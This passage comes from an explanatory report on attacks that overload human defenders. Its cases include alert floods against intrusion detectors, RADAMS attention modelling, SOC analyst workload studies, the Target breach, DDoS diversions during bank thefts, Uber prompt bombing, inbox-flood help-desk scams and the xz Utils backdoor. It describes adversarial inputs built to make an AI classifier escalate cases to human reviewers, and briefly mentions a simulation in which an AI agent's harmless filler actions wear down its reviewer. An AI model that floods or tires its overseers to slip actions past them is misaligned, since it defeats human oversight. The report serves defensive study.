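Tedesco and Aickelin set b to 20 and r to 2. They tested the defence on a recorded flood from a hacking contest at the Defcon conference. The flood set off 300,741 alerts in about 80 seconds. One bucket would let through at most 180 alerts in that time, however large the flood.

A single bucket for all alerts would be dangerous because it could hide an attack more reliably than an analyst's exhaustion would. The recorded flood produced about 3,760 alerts a second, and only two a second could pass once the bucket was empty. A real alert arriving at a random moment in the flood would have about a one in 1,900 chance of reaching the operator. Tedesco and Aickelin warn that this kind of throttling can help attackers conceal their actions.

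They therefore use many buckets and assign alerts to them with an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through a particular network. Each step has preconditions and consequences. For example, a flaw in a web server might let an intruder take control of it, which might then allow an attack on a database behind it. Software builds the graph from a scan of the network's known weaknesses.

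When an alert arrives, the software matches it to a step, looks for earlier alerts on the steps that lead there, and links any it finds into a sequence. If one is missing, it can treat that step as undetected and carry on. It needs to keep only the latest alert for each step, so a flood cannot push older evidence out of its memory.

Each step has its own bucket. A flood of alerts about the web server uses up only that step's tokens, so an alert about the database still gets through. Each rule also has its own bucket for alerts that match no step on the map.

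The software also counts the alerts it suppresses. When a token becomes available, the operator sees one alert with a note that it was repeated, for example, 4,000 times. The companion paper of 2013 calculated that software could also keep the exact time of every suppressed alert in less than a megabyte, compared with 472 megabytes for the full log, if the alerts differed only in their times.

In the test, the defence reduced the 300,741 alerts to 696 and the log from 475 megabytes to about one. In the companion paper, a token bucket without the graph reduced 300,299 alerts to 109. The two tests are not independent, because both used a Defcon recording with the same packet rate, apparently the same recording.

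These reductions are less impressive than they look. The bucket settings largely determine how many alerts come out, so a low total does not mean that the right ones got through. Tedesco and Aickelin did not test whether a real attack hidden in the flood would reach the operator. Their flood was also highly repetitive, which suits a method that counts repeats, whereas Stick varied both its rules and its addresses. If a real attack matched the same step as the decoys, it could be hidden in the run count. An attack on a weakness missing from the map would have only the ordinary bucket for its rule.

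No operators took part in the test either. At five minutes each, 696 alerts would still take 58 hours, although an analyst could dismiss many of the repeats together.

Extra alerts may also interfere with software that links alerts into sequences. In *Probabilistic Modeling and Inference for Obfuscated Cyber Attack Sequences*, Du and Yang (2018) modelled attackers who insert irrelevant actions among the real ones, and used simulations to estimate how well an ideal classifier could recognise the type of attack. They treated distracting human analysts as one motive for inserting such actions, but they measured the classifier's accuracy, not the effect on analysts.

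### A mathematical model of the flooded operator

In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) include the human operator in their model. They define an "informational denial-of-service" attack as a sequence of feints and real attacks on different targets, in which the feints use up the operator's attention. In their example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with the wrong password while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins set off so many alerts that the operators do not respond in time to the temperature sensor.

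The modelled operator can dismiss an alert as a feint, escalate it to a senior analyst, leave the inspection unfinished, or never look at it. New alerts interrupt the inspection of old ones and raise the operator's stress. The operator stays efficient under moderate stress but becomes less efficient when too many alerts arrive. Huang and Zhu take this relationship from the Yerkes–Dodson law, which comes from a 1908 experiment on mice. In the model, more experienced operators can tolerate more alerts.

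The central result, which Huang and Zhu call the product principle of attention, concerns a simplified operator who switches to every new alert that appears. Alerts arrive at random, on average β per second, and a proper inspection takes d seconds. Huang and Zhu's defence hides the next m alerts while the operator works on the current one. The chance that the operator completes the inspection is then

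p × e^(−βd) × [1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!]

where p is the chance of reaching a conclusion when given enough time. The formula depends on β and d only through their product. An attacker who doubles the rate of alerts does as much harm as one who makes each alert take twice as long to judge, and a tool that halves the inspection time cancels out a doubling of the rate.

The table applies the formula to an inspection that takes 20 seconds, with p set to 1.

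| Average gap between alerts | Inspections completed, nothing hidden | Inspections completed, next three hidden | Share of all alerts fully inspected, next three hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 51% | 99.5% | 25% |
| 15 seconds | 26% | 95% | 24% |
| 7.5 seconds | 7% | 72% | 18% |

When no alerts are hidden, the operator starts inspecting every one, so the second column also gives the share of all alerts fully inspected. When alerts are 30 seconds apart, hiding three out of every four cuts that share in half. When they are 7.5 seconds apart, hiding the same proportion more than doubles it, because an operator who sees every alert finishes inspecting almost none. Hiding alerts is therefore a poor policy when alerts are infrequent but a good one during a flood, provided that the hidden alerts matter no more than the others.

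An attacker would try to ensure that they do matter. RADAMS, Huang and Zhu's full strategy, partly accounts for this by choosing how many alerts to play down based on the category of the alert being inspected. It makes those alerts less noticeable, for example by removing the sound or using a pale colour, but the operator can still switch to them. A learning algorithm adjusts the number based on the operator's past results.

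Huang and Zhu tested RADAMS in a simulation of an industrial plant. They valued identifying a real attack at $500 or $100, depending on its target, and set the cost of each unread or unfinished alert at $300. The best policy was to play down the next three alerts, the most the simulation allowed. It reduced the expected long-run cost of the attack by 20% in one of four alert categories and by about 16% in the other three. As they raised the cost of an unread alert, the best policy for less critical alerts was to play down fewer of them, and eventually none.

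In one set of simulations, where a feint took a tenth of the resources of a real attack, RADAMS did no better than leaving the alerts alone once feints made up more than 80% of the attacks. In the earlier example of the analyst and the 300 decoys, about 97% of the alerts are decoys. When a feint took half the resources of a real attack, the attacker did best with a roughly equal mix of the two. Defences that make feints take more resources, such as connection tracking, may therefore be needed before attention management can help.

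All these percentages come from simulated operators. Huang and Zhu took their timings from earlier literature and chose the shape of the stress curve themselves. The simulated inspections last up to about 20 seconds, much shorter than many real investigations.

### Sending people the hard cases

An attacker can also overload people without setting off any alarms. Many organisations let an AI classifier decide the easy cases and send the ones it is unsure about to a person. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who wants the classifier to give no clear answer, rather than the wrong answer most attackers want, so that a person has to decide. The paper calls this a "dual denial of decision" attack because it can use up both computing power and human attention.

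The idea extends sponge attacks, in which an attacker designs inputs that make a model do as much work as possible. In one demonstration, researchers increased the response time of Microsoft's translation service from a thousandth of a second to six seconds. Tag and colleagues point out that it is easier for an organisation to add computers than to add people.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a day, and its classifier escalates 2% of them, or 200. An attacker then submits 500 applications worded to confuse the classifier. Total applications rise by only 5%, so a limit on overall volume would probably not catch the attack, but staff have 700 cases to read instead of 200. If the new cases are also harder for people to judge, the attacker increases both the arrival rate and the inspection time in Huang and Zhu's product.

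The damage from flooding depends on what happens to cases that nobody has time to read. A fail-closed system holds items until someone reviews them, so flooding it causes delay. Tag and colleagues give the example of emergency loans after a disaster, where urgent applicants would wait longer for their money. In another of their examples, a person has to look at the picture when a traffic camera can't read a number plate, and the offence may go unpunished if the person can't read it either. A fail-open system lets items through when no review is available, which gives an attacker more reason to flood it.

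Tag and colleagues present scenarios and report no experiment. They leave the question of how vulnerable real teams are to future research, and they say nobody has yet verified whether one input could mislead the machine and affect the person at the same time. Their case also relies on the claim that people's performance declines significantly on tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes, but this was not true of the experts who read mammograms in England.

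Tag and colleagues suggest monitoring reviewers for signs of overload and occasionally giving them cases with known answers. These would resemble the planted test items that helped people find rare targets, but would be used to detect when a reviewer's judgement has deteriorated. They acknowledge that an AI system would then be monitoring the people who are supposed to supervise it.

### Evidence from people

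Most of the evidence that a flood of alerts affects people's judgement comes from studies that involved no attack. The vigilance experiments and the films of hospital nurses support the assumption that extra alerts make responses worse, but neither shows how steeply a security analyst's performance would fall as the number of decoys increased.

The study of primary care clinicians, which blamed uninformative reminders more than workload, raises a more specific doubt about Huang and Zhu's model. In the model, an operator's stress depends on how many alerts arrive during an inspection, and repeats count the same as new alerts. If analysts resemble those clinicians, run counts also help by sparing analysts from seeing the same useless alert thousands of times.

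A direct test would give working analysts a realistic stream of alerts, add decoys in varying numbers and kinds, and count how many real attacks the analysts found. Measurements of analysts' everyday workloads can show how much spare capacity an attacker would have to use up, but not how analysts' judgement changes once it is gone. The simulation in which harmless filler actions wear down an AI agent's reviewer cannot show this either.

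## Overload among security analysts, 2010s to today

An attacker needs fewer decoys when the defenders are already busy. In many large organisations, the defenders work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's computer systems for attacks. Some SOCs protect their own employer, and others sell the service to many customers.

### How an analyst closes an alert

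A SOC's alerts come from many tools. Intrusion detectors such as Snort monitor the network, other software monitors individual computers, and those computers log what their users and programs do. A central program called a SIEM (security information and event management) collects this data and combines related alerts, using rules that the SOC's staff write and adjust.

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual division of labour. First-tier analysts triage incoming alerts and do the initial investigation. They pass anything too difficult to second-tier analysts, who work out which computers an attack has affected and how far it has spread. The second tier may then block traffic, disable an account or keep watching for more evidence. Employers expect the first tier to work faster because it passes on the harder cases. Some SOCs have no tiers, and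 each analyst handles a case alone.

To close an alert, an analyst has to decide whether the activity behind it was harmful. People interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) said they ask questions such as whether the activity is still going on and what was running on the server, and search the collected data for answers. Most SOCs have a playbook that sets out the steps for each kind of alert. Analysts at a SOC that sells its services often can't shut anything down, so they notify the customer, who decides what to do.

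Analysts' work depends heavily on knowing what is normal on a particular network. One analyst described a surge of unusual traffic that the network team, sitting at the next desks, could not explain. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC.

Analysts also work under conflicting pressures. Some employers judge them by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. But analysts who serve paying customers report a great deal because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines if they miss something. In signal detection terms, pressure to close cases makes an analyst's criterion for reporting an alert stricter, and fear of blame makes it looser.

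### What the "99%" means

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from a lead analyst's remark, not a measurement: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The analyst added that the team still had to look at the alarms.

The researchers surveyed 20 people online and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve agreed that most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One person said that one in every 100 they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200. The researchers recruited through senior managers they could reach, so the sample was not random.

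The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two kinds of alert. In the first, the detector is wrong. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alert because the same words form a database command that deletes data. In the second, the detector correctly finds what its rule describes, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule may flag computers with a vulnerable version of Java that a company keeps because its older systems need it. One interviewee called this second kind a benign trigger.

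Benign triggers and detector mistakes are both false alarms in the sense that something harmless set them off, and both take up an analyst's time. But a more accurate detector would remove only the mistakes. To remove benign triggers, staff have to teach the software what is normal in their organisation and update it as the organisation changes. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, though this too rests on interviewees' impressions.

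### What 115 million alerts contained

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues checked those impressions against records. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts, dated April 2018 to July 2022, from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They also read the center's reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002, 11 of them during the period the alerts cover.

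Until August 2020 the SOC received about 135,000 network alerts a day. From December 2020 the average was about 25,000, and a new system handled 45% of those by automatically blocking suspicious addresses. That left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had worked only on these alerts, eight hours a day, seven days a week, they would have had 19 seconds for each. The real load was higher, because the data excluded alerts from individual computers.

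Vendor surveys give lower figures. In a FireEye survey, described in an article in the AI Incident Database, 37% of executives at large companies said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month, and 52% of those alerts were false. FireEye sold detection software, so it had a commercial interest in the problem, and it surveyed executives rather than analysts.

Yang and colleagues worked out what had caused the 14.4 million alerts of the later period.

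| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts set off by outside companies testing the centre's defences, and 2.6 million that mostly reported logging failures. The address that looked like the most persistent attacker, active on 573 days, belonged to a test scanner that a SOC member had set up and not documented.

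The chance of coming across a typical attack was even lower than 0.01%. Three successful attacks in the later period set off 1,114 alerts, but 1,101 of those came from a single attack. The other two set off 13 in total, or about one in every 1.1 million alerts.

The noisy attack began at 3:42 on a November morning in 2021, when someone got into a database server through an account with no password. The break-in set off no alert, but two minutes later the intruder began using the server to scan other computers, and alerts started to arrive. An analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server at 7:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert.

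Delays like this fit a wider pattern in the 20 years of incident reports. More attacks began outside working hours than within them, but the SOC discovered most of them during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning. The SOC runs day and night but has fewer people on duty outside working hours. This smaller staff explains the pattern more simply than fatigue does, since tired analysts would also miss attacks during the day.

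The records contain no known case in which analysts overlooked all the alerts from a successful attack. Analysts discovered seven of the 11 attacks through network alerts. The other four set off no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from users or other sources. On the busiest of the 11 days, analysts caught an attack that accounted for 22 of 163,878 alerts. But an attack that everyone missed would not appear in the incident reports, and some of the unexplained alerts may have come from such attacks.

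### Managers, analysts and burnout

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from six industries. Fifteen of the 18 said that false positives were not a major problem, which seems to contradict Alahmadi and colleagues' survey. One explanation may be that people who regard benign triggers as correct alerts don't count them as false positives, however much time they take. The interviewees had also learned to manage the problem by adjusting their rules. One manager said it was possible to eliminate every false positive, but only by missing some real attacks.

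Managers and analysts disagreed more about how to run a SOC.

| Problem | Analysts who reported it | Managers who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Poor measures of performance | 50% | 10% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Tools that malfunction | 38% | 67% |
| Incomplete view of the network | 71% | 60% |

Managers wanted automation to speed up incident response. One analyst objected that managers cared more about automation than about the work itself, and that quality suffered as a result. Kokulu and colleagues agreed with the analysts about measurement, because incident counts and average response times don't distinguish trivial cases from serious ones. The percentages are rough because at most eight analysts answered each question, so one different answer would move a figure by at least 12 points.

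Burnout may also stem from management problems, such as the way employers assess analysts. Sundaramurthy and others proposed this explanation in earlier anthropological work on SOCs, as summarised by Alahmadi and colleagues, who argue that false alarms also cause burnout. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees found checking alerts tedious, but the study did not measure burnout or compare busy SOCs with quiet ones.

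Fieldwork and interviews can show how burnout arises, but not how common it is or how many analysts leave because of it. A SOC probably loses more than one person's hours with each departure, because a replacement needs time to learn what is normal on the network. At SOCs with sensitive customers, the replacement also needs a security clearance.

### How well analysts judge alerts

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese tested whether analysts make the right decisions, which interviews cannot show. They gave 12 analysts from a SOC in German-speaking Europe six cases from the SOC's own records. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools. For each case, they had to say whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words.

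The analysts judged 60 of the 72 alarms correctly, or 83%, but gave a good explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, software developers' ordinary work had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts correctly called it false, but only one could explain why, and some said it had simply felt normal.

Moosmann and colleagues concluded that the analysts relied on intuition. The analysts may also have known more than they wrote. Most found the time too short, and the researchers accepted only explanations that showed real understanding or would help a colleague. If intuition guided the analysts, an attacker could exploit this by repeating a harmless activity until it felt normal to them, as Patton and colleagues had warned in 2001. Vague explanations also make mistakes harder for second-tier analysts to spot.

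The 83% is less impressive given that four of the six alarms were false, so calling every alarm false would have scored 67%. The analysts recognised 41 of 48 false alarms (85%) and 19 of 24 real threats (79%). A third of the cases were real threats, a far higher share than in the Illinois records. Research on the low-prevalence effect suggests that the same people would miss more threats on an ordinary shift, although they could then consult colleagues. Security software had already blocked both real threats, and at least one participant seems to have reasoned that a blocked threat was not a concern.

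The amount of data behind an alarm did not predict how hard it was to judge. Nine of the 12 analysts were right about a case with 31,518 logged events, and nine were right about each of two cases with only two events. Moosmann and colleagues concluded that how software presents information matters more than how much information there is. The analysts often complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or in the SOC's list of equipment.

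### The Target breach of 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), based on press reports and expert analyses, traces the theft to a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November and had infected most of its cash registers by 30 November. They then installed a second program to send the card data out.

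Target had recently bought a $1.6 million malware detector from FireEye. The detector raised urgent alerts when the thieves installed the second program on 30 November and again when they updated it a few days later. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the warning to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which did not stop the theft. Target began to investigate only on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted it. Within three days it had removed nearly all the malware.

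People often attribute this failure to alert fatigue, but there is little direct evidence for that. The article in the AI Incident Database, for example, states that Target did nothing because the alerts arrived among many others that were probably false. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* quotes two outside security experts who guessed that Target received hundreds of such alerts a day. The Senate staff wrote only that the team might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system often raised alarms.

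Target's own account suggests that its security team misjudged the alert. According to the company's statement in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, the team evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If so, the team had read the alert, which analysts in Bangalore had already judged worth passing on. Long experience of false alarms could still have made the staff in Minneapolis too quick to dismiss it. But the alert also carried the generic label "malware.binary", which gave them little information about the threat.

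Banks that sued Target gave a different explanation, described in CU Times' *Court Doc Claims Target Delayed Breach Alerts* (2015). They alleged that an alert on 2 December went unheeded because Target had not fully connected the FireEye detector to its alert system. They also alleged that one employee had noticed someone using a single account to reach every register in a store, but that Target put off responding to alerts because of Cyber Monday, a major online sales day. A freeze on system changes during the shopping season allegedly made it harder to act.

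Target rejected these claims. A lawyer at Mintz cautioned in *Banks’ Class Certification Motion Trumpets Target Data Security Failings* (2015) that the filing gave the plaintiffs' version, which they had designed to show negligence. If the claim about Cyber Monday is true, the main problem was that staff who saw a warning sign could not get the company to act. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked causal power, which more rest or fewer alerts would not have given them.

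False alarms may have contributed even if they did not tire the analysts, by giving Target a reason to leave the decision to delete malware to a person. The FireEye software could delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that feature off. The two outside experts said that most customers did the same, because the software sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and interrupted email and web traffic.

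To show that fatigue was to blame, someone would need to know how many similar alerts reached Minneapolis, how many were false, and how long anyone spent on this one. Yang and colleagues use the case to illustrate the difficulty of finding real attacks among noisy alerts, but the evidence best fits Kokulu and colleagues' account, which says that the main SOC failed to act "for unknown reasons".

### Does overload cause missed attacks?

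An overloaded team can miss an attack because nobody reads the alert, or because someone reads it and misjudges it. Alerts go unread whenever more arrive than the team has time to read, as in the earlier example of the analyst and the 300 decoys.

There is much less evidence that overload worsens analysts' judgement. Kokulu, Alahmadi and their colleagues collected opinions. Yang and colleagues counted alerts but could not tell which ones analysts had looked at, and Moosmann and colleagues measured accuracy at only one workload. The best evidence still comes from the films of hospital nurses.

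Adding decoys to analysts' alerts and counting the attacks they found would not show why they missed the others. The software would also have to record whether the analyst opened each planted attack's alert, how long they spent on it and what they decided, to distinguish unread alerts from misjudged ones. Decoys also make attacks a smaller share of alerts, so analysts might miss more of them because of the low-prevalence effect, even with time to read everything. Researchers would therefore need to assign shifts at random to a light load, a heavy load with the same proportion of attacks, or a heavy load with the same number of attacks.

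Such an experiment would take a lot of analysts' time. Suppose the heavier load doubled the share of attacks that analysts miss from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, researchers would need about 200 planted attacks at each load, or 17 for each of 12 analysts. If one alert in 100 were an attack, each analyst would have to judge 1,700 alerts at each load, which would take about 18 working days at five minutes per alert. A SOC could instead spread the planted attacks over months of normal work, as long as analysts did not learn to recognise them.

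Researchers could also compare a SOC's performance before and after its workload suddenly changes. The Illinois centre's daily alerts fell by about 80% between the two periods, but the 11 successful attacks, eight before the drop and three after it, are far too few to show whether analysts did better with fewer alerts.

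## Distraction and pressure on people who grant access, 2012 to today

A bank can usually stop a fraudulent wire transfer only if someone notices it at once, so even a short delay helps a thief. By 2012, American investigators suspected that some thieves were causing such delays by giving bank staff a more urgent problem.

### Network floods during bank thefts

The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Targeting Financial Institution Employee Credentials to Conduct Wire Transfer Fraud* (2012), an alert to banks, describes thieves who used employees' stolen passwords to wire $400,000 to $900,000 abroad. Some had stolen enough passwords to both request a transfer and approve it. Before and after the transfers, some of the banks also suffered distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which hijacked computers send a website so much junk traffic that real visitors can't get through. The FBI thought these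 attacks were "likely used as a distraction", and noted that one kit for launching them cost about $200.

The OCC, which regulates national banks in the United States, also warned that attackers can use a flood to stop customers from reporting fraud and to block the bank's alerts to them. Staff might then never hear of a theft, however attentive they are.

The best-documented case began on 24 December 2012, when thieves started moving more than $900,000 out of the accounts of Ascent Builders, a construction firm in Sacramento. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2013), malware on an employee's computer blocked the bank's website and displayed a notice that the bank was offline for 24 hours. The firm phoned Bank of the West, which said everything was fine. Soon after the thieves made a batch of transfers, a flood of traffic knocked the bank's real website offline. The thieves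 made more transfers on 26 December. Ascent still did not know about the theft when KrebsOnSecurity called that morning, after interviewing one of the 62 people recruited to pass the money on.

An anonymous law enforcement source confirmed the flood to KrebsOnSecurity, but the motive is inferred from similar thefts by gangs using the same kind of malware. The bank did not comment, and no public account describes what its staff were doing when the transfers went through. The timing could also be a coincidence, since several large American banks suffered floods that winter for unrelated reasons. US prosecutors later blamed those floods on people working for Iran.

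Some people doubted the diversion theory from the start. In 2011 the FBI described it as a "belief", and KrebsOnSecurity (2011) reported that security experts were unsure why thieves would launch attacks that both banks and victims were bound to notice. An industry expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zeus gets a little help from DDoS to defraud consumers, banks* objected that a flood launched before a transfer should also stop the transfer. But a flood aimed at a bank's public website would not necessarily reach the internal system that sends wires, and at Bank of the West the first transfers went through before the flood began.

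Other reports of diversion are second-hand. Tom's Guide's *DDoS Attacks Pulling Attention Away from Bank Cyberheists* cites a security company's warning about attempted transfers of up to $2.1 million. Fudzilla repeats an analyst's account of three banks that lost millions while their security teams were restoring a website. Sony, which lost the details of about 77 million PlayStation accounts in 2011, gave the nearest thing to testimony from a defender. It told Congress that its security teams had been busy fighting denial-of-service attacks, which may have made the intrusion harder to spot, but that it did not know whether the two sets of attackers were working together. Sony had an obvious interest in an explanation that made it look less negligent.

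Denial-of-service floods are common, but very few have been proven to be diversions. The telecommunications company Verizon collects incident records every year from police forces, insurers and security firms. Its *DBIR 2018 Report* (2018) examined the claim that floods cover up data breaches. That year's data contained 21,409 denial-of-service incidents and only one breach that involved a flood. The intruders in that breach had taken over a computer to help launch the flood, so it was not a diversion. Intruders obtained data in four of 14,335 denial-of-service incidents in the 2021 edition, according to Verizon's *Denial of Service*, and in two of 6,520 in the *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025). The 2026 edition lists three such breaches among 5,514 incidents, all caused by insiders.

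These counts would probably miss a case like Ascent Builders. Verizon records a breach only when someone sees or takes confidential data, and the thieves in that case wanted money. The 2018 edition also left almost 40,000 banking malware attacks out of its main analysis because they would have obscured the other incidents.

Businesses are much more confident that DDoS attacks are used as diversions than the evidence justifies. In a survey by Kaspersky (2016), which sells protection against these attacks, 56% of businesses said they were confident that criminals had used them as a smokescreen.

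A flood of web traffic can also warn the bank of a possible theft. The FBI advised banks to alert their wire transfer staff whenever web traffic spiked, so that the staff would examine requests more closely.

### The Uber breach

The attacker who broke into Uber in September 2022 needed someone to approve a login, whereas a diversion works if staff do nothing for long enough. Many employers protect accounts with two-factor authentication, in which a phone app asks the account's owner to approve each login after someone enters the correct password. The owner has usually just typed the password, so nearly all of these requests are genuine, and approving them becomes a habit.

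According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought a contractor's password from criminals who had infected the contractor's personal device with malware. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. Dark Reading adds that the attacker had contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as technical support, and told them to accept. In messages that security researchers published at the time, the apparent attacker claimed to have sent requests for over an hour before telling the contractor that the requests would stop if they accepted one.

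This login system was fail-closed, so the attacker stayed out whenever the contractor ignored a request. But a single acceptance was enough to let the attacker in, and the attacker then reached other employees' accounts and several internal tools.

An attacker can also spread the requests over many people. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If each of n people has a probability q of accepting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is

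1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, an attacker who has the passwords of 100 employees and sends each of them one request has a 63% chance of getting in. Microsoft's figure applies only to the first request. The same person could be more likely to accept the fiftieth because they are worn down, or less likely because they have realised that something is wrong.

### Why refusing can seem worse than approving

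Repeated requests change the choice even for someone who is wide awake. Suppose that refusing a genuine request has a cost R, such as a delayed login, and that approving a fraudulent one has a cost L. Suppose also that every refusal, right or wrong, brings further nuisance with a cost N. A person who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible should refuse only if the probability of fraud is above

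(R + N) / (R + L)

If R is 1, L is 20 and there is no nuisance, the person should refuse whenever the chance of fraud is above about 5%. A nuisance of 5 raises that threshold to about 29%. The person would now approve a request that looks 20% likely to be fraudulent, although they are no worse at recognising fraud.

The person also suffers all of the nuisance, while most of the loss usually falls on the employer. If the loss feels like 10 to the person instead of 20, the threshold rises to 55%. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured the nuisance or the loss for real login requests.

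A long run of unrequested prompts is strong evidence of an attack, so an attacker who relies on nuisance alone risks alerting the target. The Uber attacker's WhatsApp message gave the contractor an innocent explanation for the prompts. This made fraud seem less likely while the prompts made it more tiresome to keep refusing.

### Number matching

Software companies responded with number matching, in which the login screen shows a short number that the account owner has to type into the phone app. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended it in 2022 to organisations that could not yet adopt stronger methods. In May 2023, Microsoft began requiring it for requests sent to its Authenticator app.

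A tired person can press an "approve" button without thinking. With number matching, the user must instead enter a number shown on the login screen. During an attack that number is on the attacker's screen, so a contractor who wants the prompts to stop can't end them by approving. Typing two digits at random would work about one time in a hundred. If the 1% of users who accept a simple request all guessed a number instead, an attacker with 100 passwords would have about a 1% chance of getting in, down from 63%.

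This protects people who approve carelessly much better than people an attacker has deceived. An attacker who is already chatting with the victim while posing as technical support can pass on the number, as the Uber attacker could have done. Security keys that check which website is requesting the login offer more protection, because the victim has no code to type or approve on someone else's behalf.

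Public evidence on how much number matching helps is mostly indirect. Verizon examined attempts to bypass two-factor authentication on Microsoft 365 accounts, using data from 2024, after Microsoft's change. The most common technique, at 31%, was stealing the token that keeps a user logged in, which requires no new approval. This fits a shift away from repeated prompts, but Verizon gives no comparable figure from before the change.

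"Prompt bombing", Verizon's name for repeated prompts, first became prominent in the same edition. Verizon attributes this mainly to better reporting by its partners, and links the technique to a couple of large state-sponsored campaigns that targeted people around the world. The increase therefore doesn't show that number matching failed. To measure the effect of number matching, a company could introduce it in randomly chosen departments first and compare how many fraudulent logins succeed with and without it.

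### Inbox floods and the false help desk

From 2024, criminals combined a nuisance with a false offer of help. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, lists this method among the common patterns in recent breaches. The attacker signs an employee up for so many mailing lists that suspicious emails fill the inbox. Someone claiming to be from the company's help desk then contacts the employee, often through Microsoft Teams, and offers to fix the problem if the employee shares access to their computer. While pretending to troubleshoot, the attacker uses that access to carry out the attack.

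In May 2024, Microsoft described the method's use in attacks that led to ransomware. The security company Sophos reported in January 2025 that one target received as many as 3,000 messages in under an hour.

Besides tiring the employee, the flood of emails creates a real fault that a help desk would want to fix, so the offer of help seems reasonable. The caller also seems trustworthy because they already know about the emails, although the only outsider likely to know is the person who caused them. Accepting the help promises immediate relief, while an employee who refuses must deal with thousands of emails alone or wait for the real help desk.

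The attacker's intent is much clearer here than in the bank cases, where a flood and a theft on the same day may have been a coincidence. Someone who poses as a technician and offers to stop a flood of emails has almost certainly arranged it.

Security software often misses these attacks. Verizon notes that the attacker runs no malicious code to get in, that Teams often accepts messages from outsiders by default, and that the remote access tool is usually part of the operating system and approved by the employer. The employee may be the only person who can notice anything wrong before the attacker has access.

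Nobody has published a reliable count of how often the method succeeds. IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches found social engineering, such as impersonating help desk staff, in 13% of attacks, at an average cost of $5.23 million, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. How many of those attacks began with an inbox flood is not clear from that figure. In companies' simulated attacks on their own staff, Verizon found a median success rate of about 2% for calls and text messages and 1.4% for emails. But it had data on only 35 phone-based campaigns, compared with 8,395 by email. A simulated call without an inbox flood also tests only half of the method.

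Employees can check such a caller by hanging up and contacting the help desk through a number they already have. In 2013, KrebsOnSecurity similarly told bank customers not to trust a phone number shown on a "down for maintenance" page. Calling back is easier if the real help desk answers quickly.

### The xz Utils backdoor

The Uber attacker claimed to have needed about an hour. The attack on xz Utils, a free file-compression program that most Linux systems include, involved more than two years of pressure on its maintainer and help with his work. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, was a volunteer who had run the project largely alone for over a decade. Russ Cox, a software engineer, assembled the public record in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

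In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept such contributions. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone was still maintaining a related version of the software. Collin apologised for the delay and said that Jia Tan had been helping privately and might have a bigger role in future.

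The complaints became harsher in June. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He also pointed out that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else. By the end of the month, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

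Jia Tan was adding changes directly by the end of 2022 and published their first release in March 2023. The attacker no longer had to get malicious code past a maintainer, because Jia Tan was now one of the people who decided what to accept.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that installed it. The malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but missing from the public source code, where other developers were more likely to look. On some Linux systems the backdoor interfered with SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely, so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands without logging in. Jia Tan and other little-known accounts then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version.

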